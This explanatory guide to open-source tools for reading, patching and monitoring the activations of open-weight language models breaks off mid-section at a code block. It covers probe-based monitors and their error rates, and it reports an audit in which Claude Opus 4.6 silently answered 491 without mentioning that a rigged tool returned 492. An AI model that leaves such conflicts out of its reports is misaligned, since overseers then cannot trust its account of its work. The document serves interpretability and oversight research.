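# Open-source tools for reading and monitoring the activations of open-weight language models

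## What are activations, and why do open weights matter for reading them?

Activations are the intermediate numbers that a neural network computes as it turns an input into an output. In a large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, they are arranged in vectors (long lists of numbers), and the model computes new ones for every piece of text it processes. Training sets the model's weights, also called parameters, which then stay the same from one input to the next.

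Anyone who runs a model on their own hardware can copy its activations with free software. Researchers use this software to work out how models arrive at their answers. *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) mentions two practical uses: detectors of made-up answers, and small classifiers that read activations to flag high-stakes conversations with far less compute than a second language model would need.

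### From text to next-token scores

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a design that dates from 2017. A tokenizer first cuts the input text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters. The cut depends on the model, but common short words usually get one token each, so "The capital of France is" probably becomes five tokens. Other words are split into several tokens. *Transformer Explainer* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2024), which describes an interactive tool that runs the small model GPT-2 in a web browser, gives the example "Data visualization empowers". This text becomes four tokens because "empowers" splits into "em" and "powers".

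The model then looks up each token's vector, called its embedding, in a table. The length of the vector is the model's width. With a width of 4,096, the phrase enters the network as five lists of 4,096 numbers.

These vectors pass through a stack of layers, 32 of them in the Llama-type model that *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines. Each layer contains an attention block and an MLP block (for multi-layer perceptron; some authors write "feed-forward network"). Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, express a layer as two additions. If x is the vector of one token as it enters the layer, then, leaving out a rescaling step before each block:

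```
x_mid = x     + Attention(x and the vectors of all earlier tokens)
x_out = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)
```

Attention moves information between tokens. It has several heads that work in parallel. In each head, the model computes three shorter vectors for every token, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the query of "is" with the keys of all five tokens, turns the comparisons into weights that add up to one, and uses those weights to average the values. The model then uses another matrix to bring the average back to full width and adds the result to the sum. If the weight on "France" is large, information about France ends up in the vector of "is". A token can draw only on itself and on earlier tokens.

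The MLP block handles each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each of the resulting numbers (the "neurons"), and multiplies the result by a second matrix to get back to the original width.

Both blocks add their output to x rather than overwriting it, so each token carries a running sum through the network. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this sum the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel. The stream does no computing itself; later layers read what earlier layers wrote to it, which stays there until another layer cancels it.

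After the last layer, the model multiplies the last token's vector by one more matrix, which gives a score for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities. The software picks a token, perhaps "Paris", appends it to the text and starts again. Each run from tokens to scores is called a forward pass.

That final matrix can also be applied to the activations of earlier layers to read words from the middle of the network. Anyone can try this on the web page *The logit lens*, which runs the phrase about France through Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model. The middle layers mostly give gibberish, and "Paris" rises in the ranking only in the late layers. The middle layers may well hold information about Paris in a form that the output matrix cannot decode, which is one reason separate tools for interpreting activations exist.

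### Which activation?

Reading an activation requires specifying a layer, a token position and a component, for example the residual stream after layer 20 at the token "France".

Position matters because information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the vector at "France" holds nothing about the "is" that follows. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* points out that only the last position has access to the whole input, which makes it a natural place to look for a property of an entire request. According to Cho and colleagues, earlier layers tend to capture low-level features of the text and later layers more abstract meaning. The components that Yu and colleagues list are the residual stream at several points, the queries, keys and values inside attention, and the inputs, neurons and outputs of the MLP. They could not read the attention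 weights because the fast attention code they ran does not expose them.

A single number in the residual stream usually means little. Elhage and colleagues observe that one could rotate the whole stream, and rotate every matrix that touches it to match, without changing the model's behaviour at all. No individual coordinate therefore has a special status. Information sits in directions, meaning weighted sums over many coordinates. MLP neurons are a partial exception: the nonlinear function acts on each of them separately, and Ferrando and colleagues explain that this makes a single neuron likelier to have a meaning of its own. (Many authors write "hidden states" or "representations" where others write "activations".)

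Some of the newest open models change the residual path, which complicates reading their activations. According to *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, by the machine-learning writer Raschka, DeepSeek V4 widens the path with a method called manifold-constrained hyper-connections, while Kimi K3 connects the residuals of different layers and weights the connections by an attention score. With hyper-connections, each token has several parallel streams, so anyone who reads activations must also choose a stream. Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Ablate and Rescue*, trained a 781-million-parameter model with four streams to test how much this choice matters. They set two streams to zero, restored one, and measured how much of the damage to the next-token probabilities was undone. With streams 1 and 3 at zero, restoring stream 3 undid about 82% of the damage and restoring stream 1 only about 67%, even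 though the two streams had rather similar contents. Their model is much smaller than DeepSeek V4, so the percentages may not carry over, but the choice of stream probably still matters in larger models, and most interpretability methods assume there is only one.

### How much data this makes

Activations take up a lot of room. Schmitt-Ulms, in *Extracting hidden states from vLLM*, works out a case for Qwen3-8B, a model of width 4,096 (vLLM is a program for serving a model to many users at once). For one request of 8,192 tokens, with four layers and two bytes per number:

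```
8,192 tokens × 4 layers × 4,096 numbers × 2 bytes = 268,435,456 bytes
```

That is about 268 MB. The text itself, at four bytes per token number, takes up 33 KB, so the activations are 8,192 times as large. A thousand such requests would fill 268 GB, and saving all the layers of a 32-layer model would take eight times that. Saving one layer at only the last token takes 8 KB per request, so a laptop can store activations from hundreds of thousands of requests. A classifier that runs inside the serving software can reduce storage further by converting each vector to a single score and discarding the vector.

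### Why the weights have to be downloadable

Getting a model's activations means running the model, which requires its weights. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, defines open weights as trained weights that anyone may download and run, and open source as open weights plus the training data and code. Few models meet the stricter standard. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none with the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. The weights are enough for reading activations, but without the training data, nobody outside the developer can check whether the model was trained on a probe's test texts.

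Claude and the main GPT models are available only through an API, which lets a customer send text to the provider's computers and receive a reply. An API that returns only text does not expose anything described above, from the residual stream to the full list of next-token scores. The provider can still read all of it and build its own monitors. A customer could feed the same conversation to an open model and read that model's activations, but these would reflect how a different network processes the text. IBM's *A new way of debugging open-weight models* describes vLLM-Hook, a plugin that can inspect and alter a model's internals inside vLLM but works only on open-weight models. The same article cites a count by the testing firm Artificial Analysis in which 84 of the 150 highest-performing models had open weights.

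Some open-weight models are very hard to run. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters (Kimi, 2026). Even at half a byte per parameter, its weights take up 1.4 terabytes, which requires a cluster of graphics processors. Qwen3-8B needs about 16 GB at two bytes per parameter and fits on one good graphics card. A small team can do much of its work with activations only on smaller models like this one.

A team that uses only open-weight models also gives up some capability, about three months' worth on a recent estimate. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag from the first day a publicly available closed model matched the best open model's benchmark score. On December 3, 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 337 points, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Claude Fable 5.2 led overall with 368. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo,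 was 177 days behind. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private, so open models could be further behind the best models in existence.

Other measures give somewhat longer lags. Epoch AI, a research group, finds an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its index of general capability. Barry estimates in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the top open model, GLM-5.3, is six to seven months behind in cybersecurity skills. The forum post *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on those with public data and eight to ten months on those with private data. One plausible explanation is that public test questions end up in training data, which would make the private figure more accurate. Either way, researchers studying the best open models are working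 with systems less than a year behind the frontier, though outsiders cannot check whether a given finding also holds for the closed models.

### Inspecting, intervening, probing and monitoring

People do four different things with activations, usually using hooks. A hook is a small function that attaches to a point in the model and copies or changes what passes through.

Researchers can inspect activations by copying the vectors and looking at them, or intervene by changing the vectors while the model runs. For example, they could replace the vector at "France" with the vector at "Italy" from a parallel run. If "Rome" then becomes a more likely answer than "Paris", that vector has a causal role in the answer. Changing activations to make the model behave differently is usually called steering.

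Probing means training a small classifier, called a probe, on many stored activation vectors with labels, for example from harmful and harmless requests. If the probe works well, the activations contain the information, but the model may not use it. Testing whether it does requires intervening on the activations. Monitoring means running a probe while the model serves users and applying a rule when the score is high, such as stopping the reply or passing the conversation to a human reviewer.

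### Thresholds and error rates

A probe produces a score, while a monitor has to decide something. The threshold is the score at or above which it raises an alarm. Suppose a probe for harmful requests scores ten requests that a person has already labelled (the numbers are invented):

| Request | Label | Score | Alarm at 0.90? | Alarm at 0.60? | Alarm at 0.30? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | harmful | 0.97 | yes | yes | yes |
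| B | harmful | 0.91 | yes | yes | yes |
| C | harmless | 0.84 | no | yes | yes |
| D | harmful | 0.78 | no | yes | yes |
| E | harmful | 0.66 | no | yes | yes |
| F | harmless | 0.52 | no | no | yes |
| G | harmless | 0.41 | no | no | yes |
| H | harmful | 0.35 | no | no | yes |
| I | harmless | 0.20 | no | no | no |
| J | harmless | 0.08 | no | no | no |

The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful requests that set off the alarm, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless requests that do. At a threshold of 0.60, the TPR is 80% (four out of five) and the FPR is 20% (one out of five). Raising the threshold to 0.90 removes the false alarm but lowers the TPR to 40%. At 0.30, every harmful request sets off the alarm, but the FPR rises to 60%.

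AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) needs no threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. Five harmful and five harmless requests make 25 pairs. Of the harmful requests, A and B each outscore all five harmless ones, D and E each outscore four, and H outscores two. That makes 20 of the 25 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.80. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1.

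AUROC is useful for comparing probes, but an operator can't use it to predict how many false alarms a monitor will raise. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful. Out of a million requests, a monitor with the 0.60 threshold and the rates above would catch 80 of the 100 harmful ones and raise about 200,000 false alarms. Ten examples are also too few to show that a monitor's FPR is tolerable, because with only five harmless requests, the smallest measurable FPR above zero is 20%.

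A probe that separates examples in a coding notebook scores well on data that its maker chose. Knowing its error rates as a monitor in use requires fixing a threshold and measuring the TPR and FPR at that threshold on the kind of requests the monitor actually receives.

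## Which libraries read and change activations in research code?

Most open models run in PyTorch, a Python library for neural networks. Researchers usually load them with Transformers, a library from Hugging Face, the company that hosts most of the weights. PyTorch and Transformers can read activations on their own. The interpretability libraries built on top of them mainly save work by giving corresponding parts of different models the same name and by shortening the code needed to edit activations.

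### Hooks and hidden states

A PyTorch model is a tree of modules. GPT-2 small, the model in the examples below, has 12 layers, which the code calls blocks. Each block is a module that contains an attention module and an MLP module. When a module runs, its `forward` method turns input tensors (arrays of numbers) into an output. A forward hook is a function that PyTorch calls right after `forward`, with the module, its inputs and its output as arguments. If the hook returns nothing, PyTorch keeps the original output. If it returns a value, PyTorch uses that value instead.

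This code copies one activation, assuming `model` and `tokenizer` come from Transformers:

```python
saved = []

def copy_last_token(module, inputs, output):
    saved.append(output[0, -1].detach().clone())

handle = model.transformer.h[6].register_forward_hook(copy_last_token)
model(**tokenizer("The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", return_tensors="pt"))
handle.remove()
```

Python counts from zero, so `h[6]` is the seventh block. Its output has three dimensions (text in the batch, token, and GPT-2's width of 768), so `[0, -1]` selects the 768 numbers for the last token of the first text. The final line removes the hook, which would otherwise keep copying the output on every later run. When the model generates a reply, the hook runs once per forward pass. After the first pass, the output normally covers only the newest token, because the model reuses stored keys and values for the earlier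 ones.

Transformers also has a built-in option, `output_hidden_states=True`, that needs no hook. For GPT-2 small it returns 13 tensors, the embeddings followed by one tensor per block, so the output of `h[6]` is at index 7, not 6. In GPT-2 and many other models, the last tensor is taken after a final rescaling step, so it is not the raw residual stream. The option can't edit activations, and it returns every layer at every token, even if a probe needs only one vector.

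Hooks and hidden states only give access to values at module boundaries. If a module computes an intermediate value and doesn't return it, a hook on that module never receives it. Attention weights are the usual example. Many models compute attention with a fused kernel, a single program on the graphics processor that does several steps at once. The popular FlashAttention kernels never write the full table of attention weights to memory, so it can't be copied.

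"Eager" attention, a plain implementation that carries out the steps one by one, avoids this problem. TransformerLens, the first of the libraries below, uses it. The library's reference page, *transformer_lens.model_bridge.supported_architectures package*, explains that it switches one model family to eager attention so that hooks can access the attention weights. Eager attention uses a lot of memory on long texts. With 32 heads and 8,192 tokens, the attention weights of a single layer take up 4.3 GB at two bytes each.

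### TransformerLens

Neel Nanda created TransformerLens in 2022, after leaving Anthropic's interpretability team and finding little open software for studying the internals of models. Its interface is based on Garcon, a tool Anthropic had built for its own researchers. A user can run a model and keep all its activations in a cache, or attach functions that change activations at named points.

Until version 3.0, TransformerLens loaded the weights of every supported model into its own transformer code, called HookedTransformer. An analysis written for GPT-2 would also run on a Llama model, because both used the same code and hook points. But someone had to fit each new architecture into that code by hand, which Larson (2026), in *TransformerLens 3.0*, calls the biggest pain point of the earlier versions. Any difference from the Hugging Face implementation could also be a hidden bug. Support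 fell behind the models people wanted to study, and version 2.0 covered only about two dozen model families.

Larson, the project's main maintainer, released version 3.0 in April 2026. It leaves the Hugging Face model unchanged and wraps it in an object called TransformerBridge. An adapter for each architecture records the location of components such as embeddings, attention and MLPs, and attaches hooks with standard names to them. Adding an architecture now means writing an adapter, which is much less work than writing a second copy of the model. The release covered 48 architectures and about 9,000 models. The old HookedTransformer still works, but Larson intends to remove it in the next major version.

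Coverage has grown quickly since. According to the project's September 2026 README, *A library for mechanistic interpretability of GPT-style language models*, the library supports more than 15,000 models in over 140 architecture families. AI helped write some of the new adapters. Larson had announced a Claude-based tool for drafting them, and the project's change log credits Claude Fable 5 as co-author of a large batch.

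These counts include models that nobody has checked. According to the same log, the maintainers tested the MiniMax-M2 adapter on a tiny model with the same architecture and listed the real model, which has more than 100 billion parameters, as awaiting a test on bigger hardware. Using a tiny model is a reasonable way to test the adapter's logic, but it could miss problems that appear only in the full model. The table on the page *TransformerBridge Models* lists each model's status and verification date, so it is a good first place to look when choosing a model.

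The hook names are mostly easy to follow. In *TransformerBridge Model Structure*, `blocks.6.hook_in` is the residual stream entering block 6 and `blocks.6.hook_out` is the stream leaving it. However, the page lists `attn.hook_out` both as the residual stream after attention and as the output of the attention module. These are different vectors, because the stream after attention is the sum of the module's output and the stream before it. A user who needs one of them can check which one the hook returns by comparing its value with the block's input.

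The old loader also adjusted a model's weights by default to make some analyses easier. TransformerLens now leaves the weights as published unless the user asks for the adjustment, so old notebooks can produce different activations after an upgrade.

### nnsight and remote models

nnsight comes from a group at Northeastern University and works with any PyTorch model, including image generators. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, in *NNsight and NDIF* (2025), designed it around a practical problem: the largest open models are too big for most academic researchers to run. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of Llama 3.1 405B alone take up 810 GB, more than ten graphics processors with 80 GB of memory can hold.

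nnsight separates the experiment from the machine that runs the model. The researcher writes code to read and edit activations inside a `with model.trace(...)` block. In the original design, nnsight records these operations as an intervention graph instead of running them immediately. The graph lists the operations and the points where they connect to the model's own computation. It can run locally or be sent to a server that has the model loaded. The server runs the graph's operations during the forward pass and returns only the values that the researcher marked with `.save()`.

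Later versions look the same to the user but work differently inside. According to the package page for version 0.6.2, NDIF's *nnsight*, the software captures the code in the block and runs it in a separate thread. When the code needs a layer's output, the thread waits until the model has computed that layer and an ordinary PyTorch hook passes it the value. The code must therefore read layers in the order the model computes them. If it reads layer 5 and then tries to read layer 2, nnsight stops with an error because the model has already passed layer 2.

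nnsight can also reach some values inside a module. Its `.source` feature rewrites the module's `forward` method so that every operation in it gets a hook. That exposes whatever goes into and comes out of a fused kernel, though presumably not what happens within it.

The server side is the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a research computing project with funding from the US National Science Foundation. Adding `remote=True` to a trace sends it there. As of April 2026, anyone could register for an API key and use NDIF for free. NDIF's *Get Started* listed several sizes of Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1 among the hosted models and described all of them as open for public use. On its home page, *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI*, NDIF also listed OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, GPT-J-6B and the image generator FLUX.1-Schnell, and offered to load other models on demand, including checkpoints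 (copies saved partway through training). The list changes, and NDIF keeps the current one on a status page.

Most of these models are well behind the best open ones of late 2026, so NDIF is better for studying large models in general than for studying the newest ones. A remote run also sends the prompts to someone else's computers, which rules it out for many confidential conversations. An organization with enough hardware could run the server itself, since the code is under the MIT licence, according to *National Deep Inference Fabric*, an entry in Ecosyste.ms' index of open-source software.

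### Activation patching in both libraries

Activation patching is the usual name for swapping in an activation from another prompt, as in the earlier example of France and Italy. The code here uses the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", which GPT-2 small continues with "Paris", and "The Colosseum is in the city of", where the right answer is "Rome". It saves the residual stream after block 6 at the last token of the Colosseum prompt and puts it into the Eiffel Tower run. It measures the score of "Rome" minus the score of "Paris" before and after the swap.

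Both versions share these lines:

```python
source = "The Colosseum is in the city of"
target = "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of"

def gap(logits):      # score of " Rome" minus score of " Paris"
    rome = model.tokenizer.encode(" Rome")[-1]
    paris = model.tokenizer.encode(" Paris")[-1]
    return (logits[0, -1, rome] - logits[0, -1, paris]).item()
```

In TransformerLens:

```python
from transformer_lens.model_bridge import TransformerBridge
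model = TransformerBridge.boot_transformers("openai-community/gpt2", device="cpu")
src = model.to_tokens(source, prepend_bos=False)
tgt = model.to_tokens(target, prepend_bos=False)

_, cache = model.run_with_cache(src)
saved = cache["blocks.6.hook_out"][0, -1].detach().clone()

def patch(activation, hook):
    activation[0, -1] = saved
    return activation

before = model(tgt)
after = model.run_with_hooks(tgt, fwd_hooks=[("blocks.6.hook_out", patch)])
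print(gap(before), gap(after))
```

`prepend_bos=False` stops TransformerLens from adding a start-of-text token before the prompt. nnsight does not add one here, so the two versions process the same input.

In nnsight, following the current package page, NDIF's *nnsight*:

```python
from nnsight import TransformersModel
model = TransformersModel("openai-community/gpt2", dispatch=True)

with model.trace(source):
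    saved = model.transformer.h[6].output[0, -1].save()

with model.trace(target):
    before = model.output.logits.save()

with model.trace(target):
    model.transformer.h[6].output[0, -1] = saved
    after = model.output.logits.save()

print(gap(before), gap(after))
```

The TransformerLens version puts the edit in a separate function and refers to the activation by a standard name. The nnsight version reads from top to bottom, but it uses GPT-2's name for its blocks, `transformer.h`, so it would need changing for a Llama model.

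nnsight code from a few months ago can also go wrong without an error. In version 0.6.2, a GPT-2 block returned a tuple, a small container with the activations as its first item, so users wrote `output[0]` to unpack it. In version 0.8.4 the block returns the activations directly, and `output[0]` selects the first text in the batch. An old script that sets `output[0][:]` to zero will still run, but with several texts it changes only the first.

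### What patching shows about cause

If "Rome" becomes more likely relative to "Paris" after the swap, something in that vector affects the answer, because the swap was the only change made to the run. Reading activations alone can't show this, since a model may not use the information that a probe finds.

Researchers often express the effect as a share of the full difference between the two prompts:

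```
share = (gap after patching − gap on target) / (gap on source − gap on target)
```

Suppose the gap is −3 on the Eiffel Tower prompt, +2 on the Colosseum prompt and −0.5 after patching (the numbers are invented). The share is then 2.5 / 5, or 50%.

The share depends heavily on the layer. The code swaps the vector of only one token, so attention in blocks 7 to 11 can still bring in information about the Eiffel Tower from earlier tokens, which pulls the answer back towards "Paris". After the last block there is no more attention, and the scores for the next token depend only on the swapped vector. Patching there must give 100%, apart from rounding, which makes it a good test of the code. At the first block the vector mostly represents the word "of", which is the same in both prompts, so the share will probably be close to zero. Repeating the patch at all 12 blocks shows roughly where information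 about the city reaches the last token.

A large effect doesn't show what in the vector caused it. Patching replaces all 768 numbers, and the prompts may differ in more than the city. For example, if one prompt has more tokens than the other, the vector also encodes a different position. A useful control is to patch in a vector from a prompt about another Paris landmark. If "Paris" loses much of its lead there too, the swap itself is disturbing the model, and the Colosseum result is weaker evidence that the city caused the effect.

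A small effect is harder to interpret because the information may not have reached the last token yet, or may also be present in other vectors that the patch did not change. Patching several tokens at once can help distinguish these cases.

### Smaller libraries

nnterp removes the naming problem from the nnsight example. Every model family has its own names for its parts, so code for GPT-2 fails on Llama even when the experiment is the same. nnterp, which Clément Dumas introduced in 2025, renames the parts of each model to something close to Llama's scheme while leaving the Hugging Face code underneath unchanged. With nnterp, `model.layers_output[6]` means the same thing in GPT-2, Llama and Gemma. According to the README in Ecosyste.ms' *nnterp*, it also runs quick checks whenever it loads a model, and it includes ready-made functions for the logit lens (reading words from middle layers),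 for patching between prompts and for steering. As of January 2026 it had no access to separate queries, keys and values, which TransformerLens does offer.

pyvene, from Stanford University, describes an intervention as a configuration: which layer, which component, which positions and what kind of change. Researchers can save that description and share it along with the model. pyvene can also train an intervention. Instead of swapping a whole vector, it can search for the few directions whose swap changes the answer in the way a hypothesis predicts. This gives a more precise answer to the question that patching leaves open, about which part of the vector matters, although a trained search can also find directions that the model does not normally use.

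baukit, by David Bau, one of the researchers behind nnsight and NDIF, is much smaller. Its main tool, `Trace`, puts a PyTorch hook in a `with` block and removes it automatically at the end. It can also stop the forward pass once it has the requested layer. For a probe on an early layer of a deep model, that saves most of the computation.

In *Interpreto*, Poché, Mullor and colleagues (2025) present a package that is for explaining a model's outputs and has little to do with editing. It combines two kinds of method. The first kind, a set of ten attribution methods, estimates how much each word of the input contributed to an output. The second kind extracts activations through nnsight, finds recurring patterns in them, labels the patterns and estimates how much each one matters to the output. In their comparison of libraries, TransformerLens, nnsight and nnterp cover only the first of these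 four steps, extracting activations. They report that attributions usually take seconds and that small runs of the second kind take minutes on an RTX 3080, a consumer graphics card. They listed training a probe on labelled examples as future work.

### Choosing a library

A plain hook or `output_hidden_states` is enough for a first probe on one layer, and it involves less software that can break. TransformerLens is better for work on individual attention heads because it gives their queries, keys, values and weights fixed names. nnsight is better for models that don't fit on local hardware or that aren't language models, and nnterp is worth adding when the same experiment has to run on several model families.

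The table compares the four libraries that build directly on Hugging Face models or on nnsight. All four use the MIT licence, which allows commercial use as long as copies keep the copyright notice.

| Library | Models | Editing | Remote use | Licence | Latest release or update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransformerLens | More than 15,000 language models, not all verified | Functions attached to named hook points | No | MIT | 3.0 in April 2026, with updates since |
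| nnsight | Any PyTorch model | Python code inside a trace | Yes, on NDIF with a free key | MIT | 0.8.4, November 2026 |
| nnterp | Hugging Face language models | As in nnsight, plus ready-made patching and steering | Through nnsight | MIT | Code updated January 2026 |
| Interpreto | Hugging Face language models, with more than 15 architectures tested | Not a main feature | No | MIT | Introduced 2025 |

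## Which tools translate activations into readable concepts or text?

A copied activation is a list of thousands of numbers, and three families of free tools turn it into something a person can read. The logit lens and the tuned lens produce words from the model's vocabulary. Sparse autoencoders produce a short list of labelled features. A newer group of language models describes an activation in whole sentences, which are easier to read than the other tools' output but harder to check.

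### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The logit lens, which applies the model's output matrix to a middle layer, comes from a 2020 post by an anonymous blogger called nostalgebraist. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, gives the formula, in which h is the activation, norm is the model's final rescaling step and W_U is the output matrix:

```
readout = the k highest-scoring tokens in  W_U · norm(h)
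```

Take a toy model with a width of two and a vocabulary of three tokens, and let h be (3, 4). The rescaling step divides h by the root mean square of its entries, 3.54, which gives (0.85, 1.13). Each token has its own row in W_U. Multiplying the row by the rescaled vector, entry by entry, and adding up the results gives the token's score:

| Token | Row of W_U | Score | Probability after softmax |
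|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | (1, 2) | 3.11 | 72% |
| Rome | (2, 0) | 1.70 | 18% |
| the | (0, 1) | 1.13 | 10% |

The logit lens needs no training and takes one matrix multiplication, but it often gives gibberish for middle layers, as it did with the sentence about France.

The tuned lens, which Nora Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, adds a learned correction for each layer:

```
scores = W_U · norm(A h + b)
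```

Training adjusts the matrix A and the vector b until the resulting probabilities are close to those from the model's last layer. The model's own predictions serve as the targets, so training needs no labeled data. The correction usually makes middle layers much more readable, but it can also pick up clues to the final answer at a layer where the model has not yet computed the answer. Both lenses output single tokens, so they are poor at showing ideas that take a phrase to express.

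### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its own vocabulary from the activations. It rewrites each activation x as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

```
f    = ReLU(W_enc (x − b_dec) + b_enc)            encoder
x'   = W_dec f + b_dec                            decoder
loss = ‖x − x'‖² + λ · (sum of the entries of f)
```

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The list f has one entry per feature, and each column of W_dec is one feature's direction. The first part of the loss is the reconstruction error. The second part grows with the total strength of the active features, so training pushes most entries of f to zero. *Structural Instability of Feature Composition* (2026) describes an SAE of this kind for the middle layer of Qwen-VL-Chat, a model that handles images and text. The SAE has 32,768 features for activations of width 4,096, and about 40 features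 are active at a time with λ at 0.05. Newer designs control the number of active features more directly. TopK keeps only the k largest entries, and JumpReLU gives each feature its own threshold.

The features come without names, so researchers label each one by running the SAE over a large body of text, collecting the passages where the feature is strongest and asking a language model what they have in common. A second model then uses the label to predict how active the feature will be on other passages, and researchers score the label by how closely the predictions match the real values. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) notes that a label can score well on this test by capturing something that merely tends to occur along with whatever the feature responds to, and then fail on different data. For example, a feature labelled "deception" might respond to stories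 about liars but not activate when the model itself lies.

### Dictionaries, browsers and circuit graphs

Training SAEs for a whole model takes a lot of computing, so most people download existing ones. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) provides JumpReLU SAEs for every layer of five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. According to Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, every SAE for a pretrained model also has a version fine-tuned for the matching chat model.

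*Qwen-Scope* (2026) provides SAEs for all layers of seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, the largest with 35 billion parameters. Six of the seven are base models, which have had no chat training. A team studying a chat model may therefore be better off with the SAEs from *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which are for the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3-1.7B, 4B and 8B, though they cover only some layers of the 8B model. The company Goodfire released SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B in January 2025.

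The Qwen-Scope SAE for one layer of Qwen3-8B has 65,536 features, so its two matrices hold about 537 million numbers, or 1.07 GB at two bytes each. The SAEs for all 36 layers take up about 39 GB, more than twice as much as the model. Most projects need SAEs for only one or two layers.

SAELens is the usual Python library for training and loading SAEs. The model page for Google's *Gemma Scope 2* gives this loading code, shown here with the page's example names for GPT-2 small:

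```python
from sae_lens import SAE
sae, cfg_dict, sparsity = SAE.from_pretrained(
    release="gpt2-small-res-jb",
    sae_id="blocks.8.hook_resid_pre",
)
```

`sae.encode(x)` returns the features of an activation, and `sae.decode(f)` rebuilds the activation from them. The activation must come from the model, layer and component that the SAE was trained on, in this case the residual stream entering block 8.

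Neuronpedia is a website for looking up features without writing code. A feature's page shows its label and the passages that activate it most, and visitors can steer some models with a feature to see what changes. The demo for Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) focuses on safety-relevant features in the 27-billion-parameter chat model.

Attribution graphs show how one active feature led to another, which a list of active features doesn't. The open-source library circuit-tracer, which members of Anthropic's Fellows programme released in 2025, draws these graphs. It replaces each MLP block with a transcoder, a relative of the SAE that predicts the block's output from its input using sparse features. It then calculates how much each active feature adds to later features and to the score of the next token, and removes the weak links. Gemma Scope 2 includes transcoders for this purpose.

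*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) gives an example from an audit of Claude Opus 4.6. The model had to solve a sum with a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. In the attribution graph, an "ends in 91" feature from before the tool call outweighed an "ends in 92" feature on the tool's output, so the model had apparently worked out the answer in advance and relied on it. Graphs like this leave out whatever the transcoders fail to reconstruct. They also treat the attention weights as fixed, so they can't explain why the model attended to one token and not another.

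### Reconstruction error and the comparison with probes

Researchers often measure what an SAE loses by replacing a model's activation with the SAE's reconstruction of it. "Loss recovered" is 1 if the model then predicts text as well as before, and 0 if it does as badly as with the activation deleted. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports 0.989 for an SAE with about 65,000 features on Qwen3-8B. Scores tend to be high because deleting a layer's activations makes predictions much worse. If deletion raised the prediction loss from 2 to 12 (invented numbers), a score of 0.989 would still mean a loss of 2.11, and an increase of 0.11 can separate a good model from a clearly weaker one.

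Better reconstruction also doesn't guarantee more useful features. In the same comparison, an SAE trained on 1% as much data recovered slightly less of the loss (0.984) than the one trained on all the data. Yet a classifier using only the single best feature for a task scored higher with the 1% SAE, at 0.703 compared with 0.669.

SAEs might still help to detect a concept if their features were cleaner than raw activations. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni et al., 2025) tested this by comparing classifiers built on SAE features with ordinary classifiers built on raw activations, including linear probes. The tests covered cases where training examples were few, classes were very unequal in size, some labels were wrong, or the test data differed from the training data. SAE classifiers did better on some datasets. But when the researchers chose the most promising classifier for each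 dataset, including SAE classifiers among the options did not consistently improve results.

A newer paper, *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection* (Drechsel and Herbold, 2026), reached a similar conclusion. It compared single features from pretrained SAEs with directions built for a concept chosen in advance, on 15 tasks and ten models. The targeted directions were best both at detecting concepts and at changing the model's behaviour. The best detector used the average difference between activations for contrasting examples, such as "he" and "she" in the same sentence, while the best method for changing behaviour used gradients. The comparison somewhat favours the targeted methods, because they use labelled examples to build the direction, whereas the SAE method uses them only to pick a feature. But a team that wants to detect something specific usually has such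 examples or can make them.

An SAE is more useful when researchers don't yet know what to look for. However, when Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, it said its interpretability team had given lower priority to fundamental research on SAEs.

### Models that write about activations

LatentQA, by Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, trains a language model to answer questions about another model's activations. The training data come from conversations in which the researchers gave the other model an instruction, so they know the correct answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reproduce an example in which a user asks the assistant to construct a logical paradox involving quantum mechanics in its next reply. The model being trained receives activations from the conversation, is asked how the assistant engages the user, and learns to answer that the assistant presents logical paradoxes.

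Activation oracles, from a group led by Adam Karvonen, extend this method to more kinds of training data. As Denamganaï describes them, an oracle is a copy of the model under study with a small set of added weights. It trains on LatentQA's questions, on yes/no classification questions, and on guessing the tokens before or after an activation. Its prompt contains a placeholder token. After the oracle's second layer, the software changes the vector r at that token:

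```
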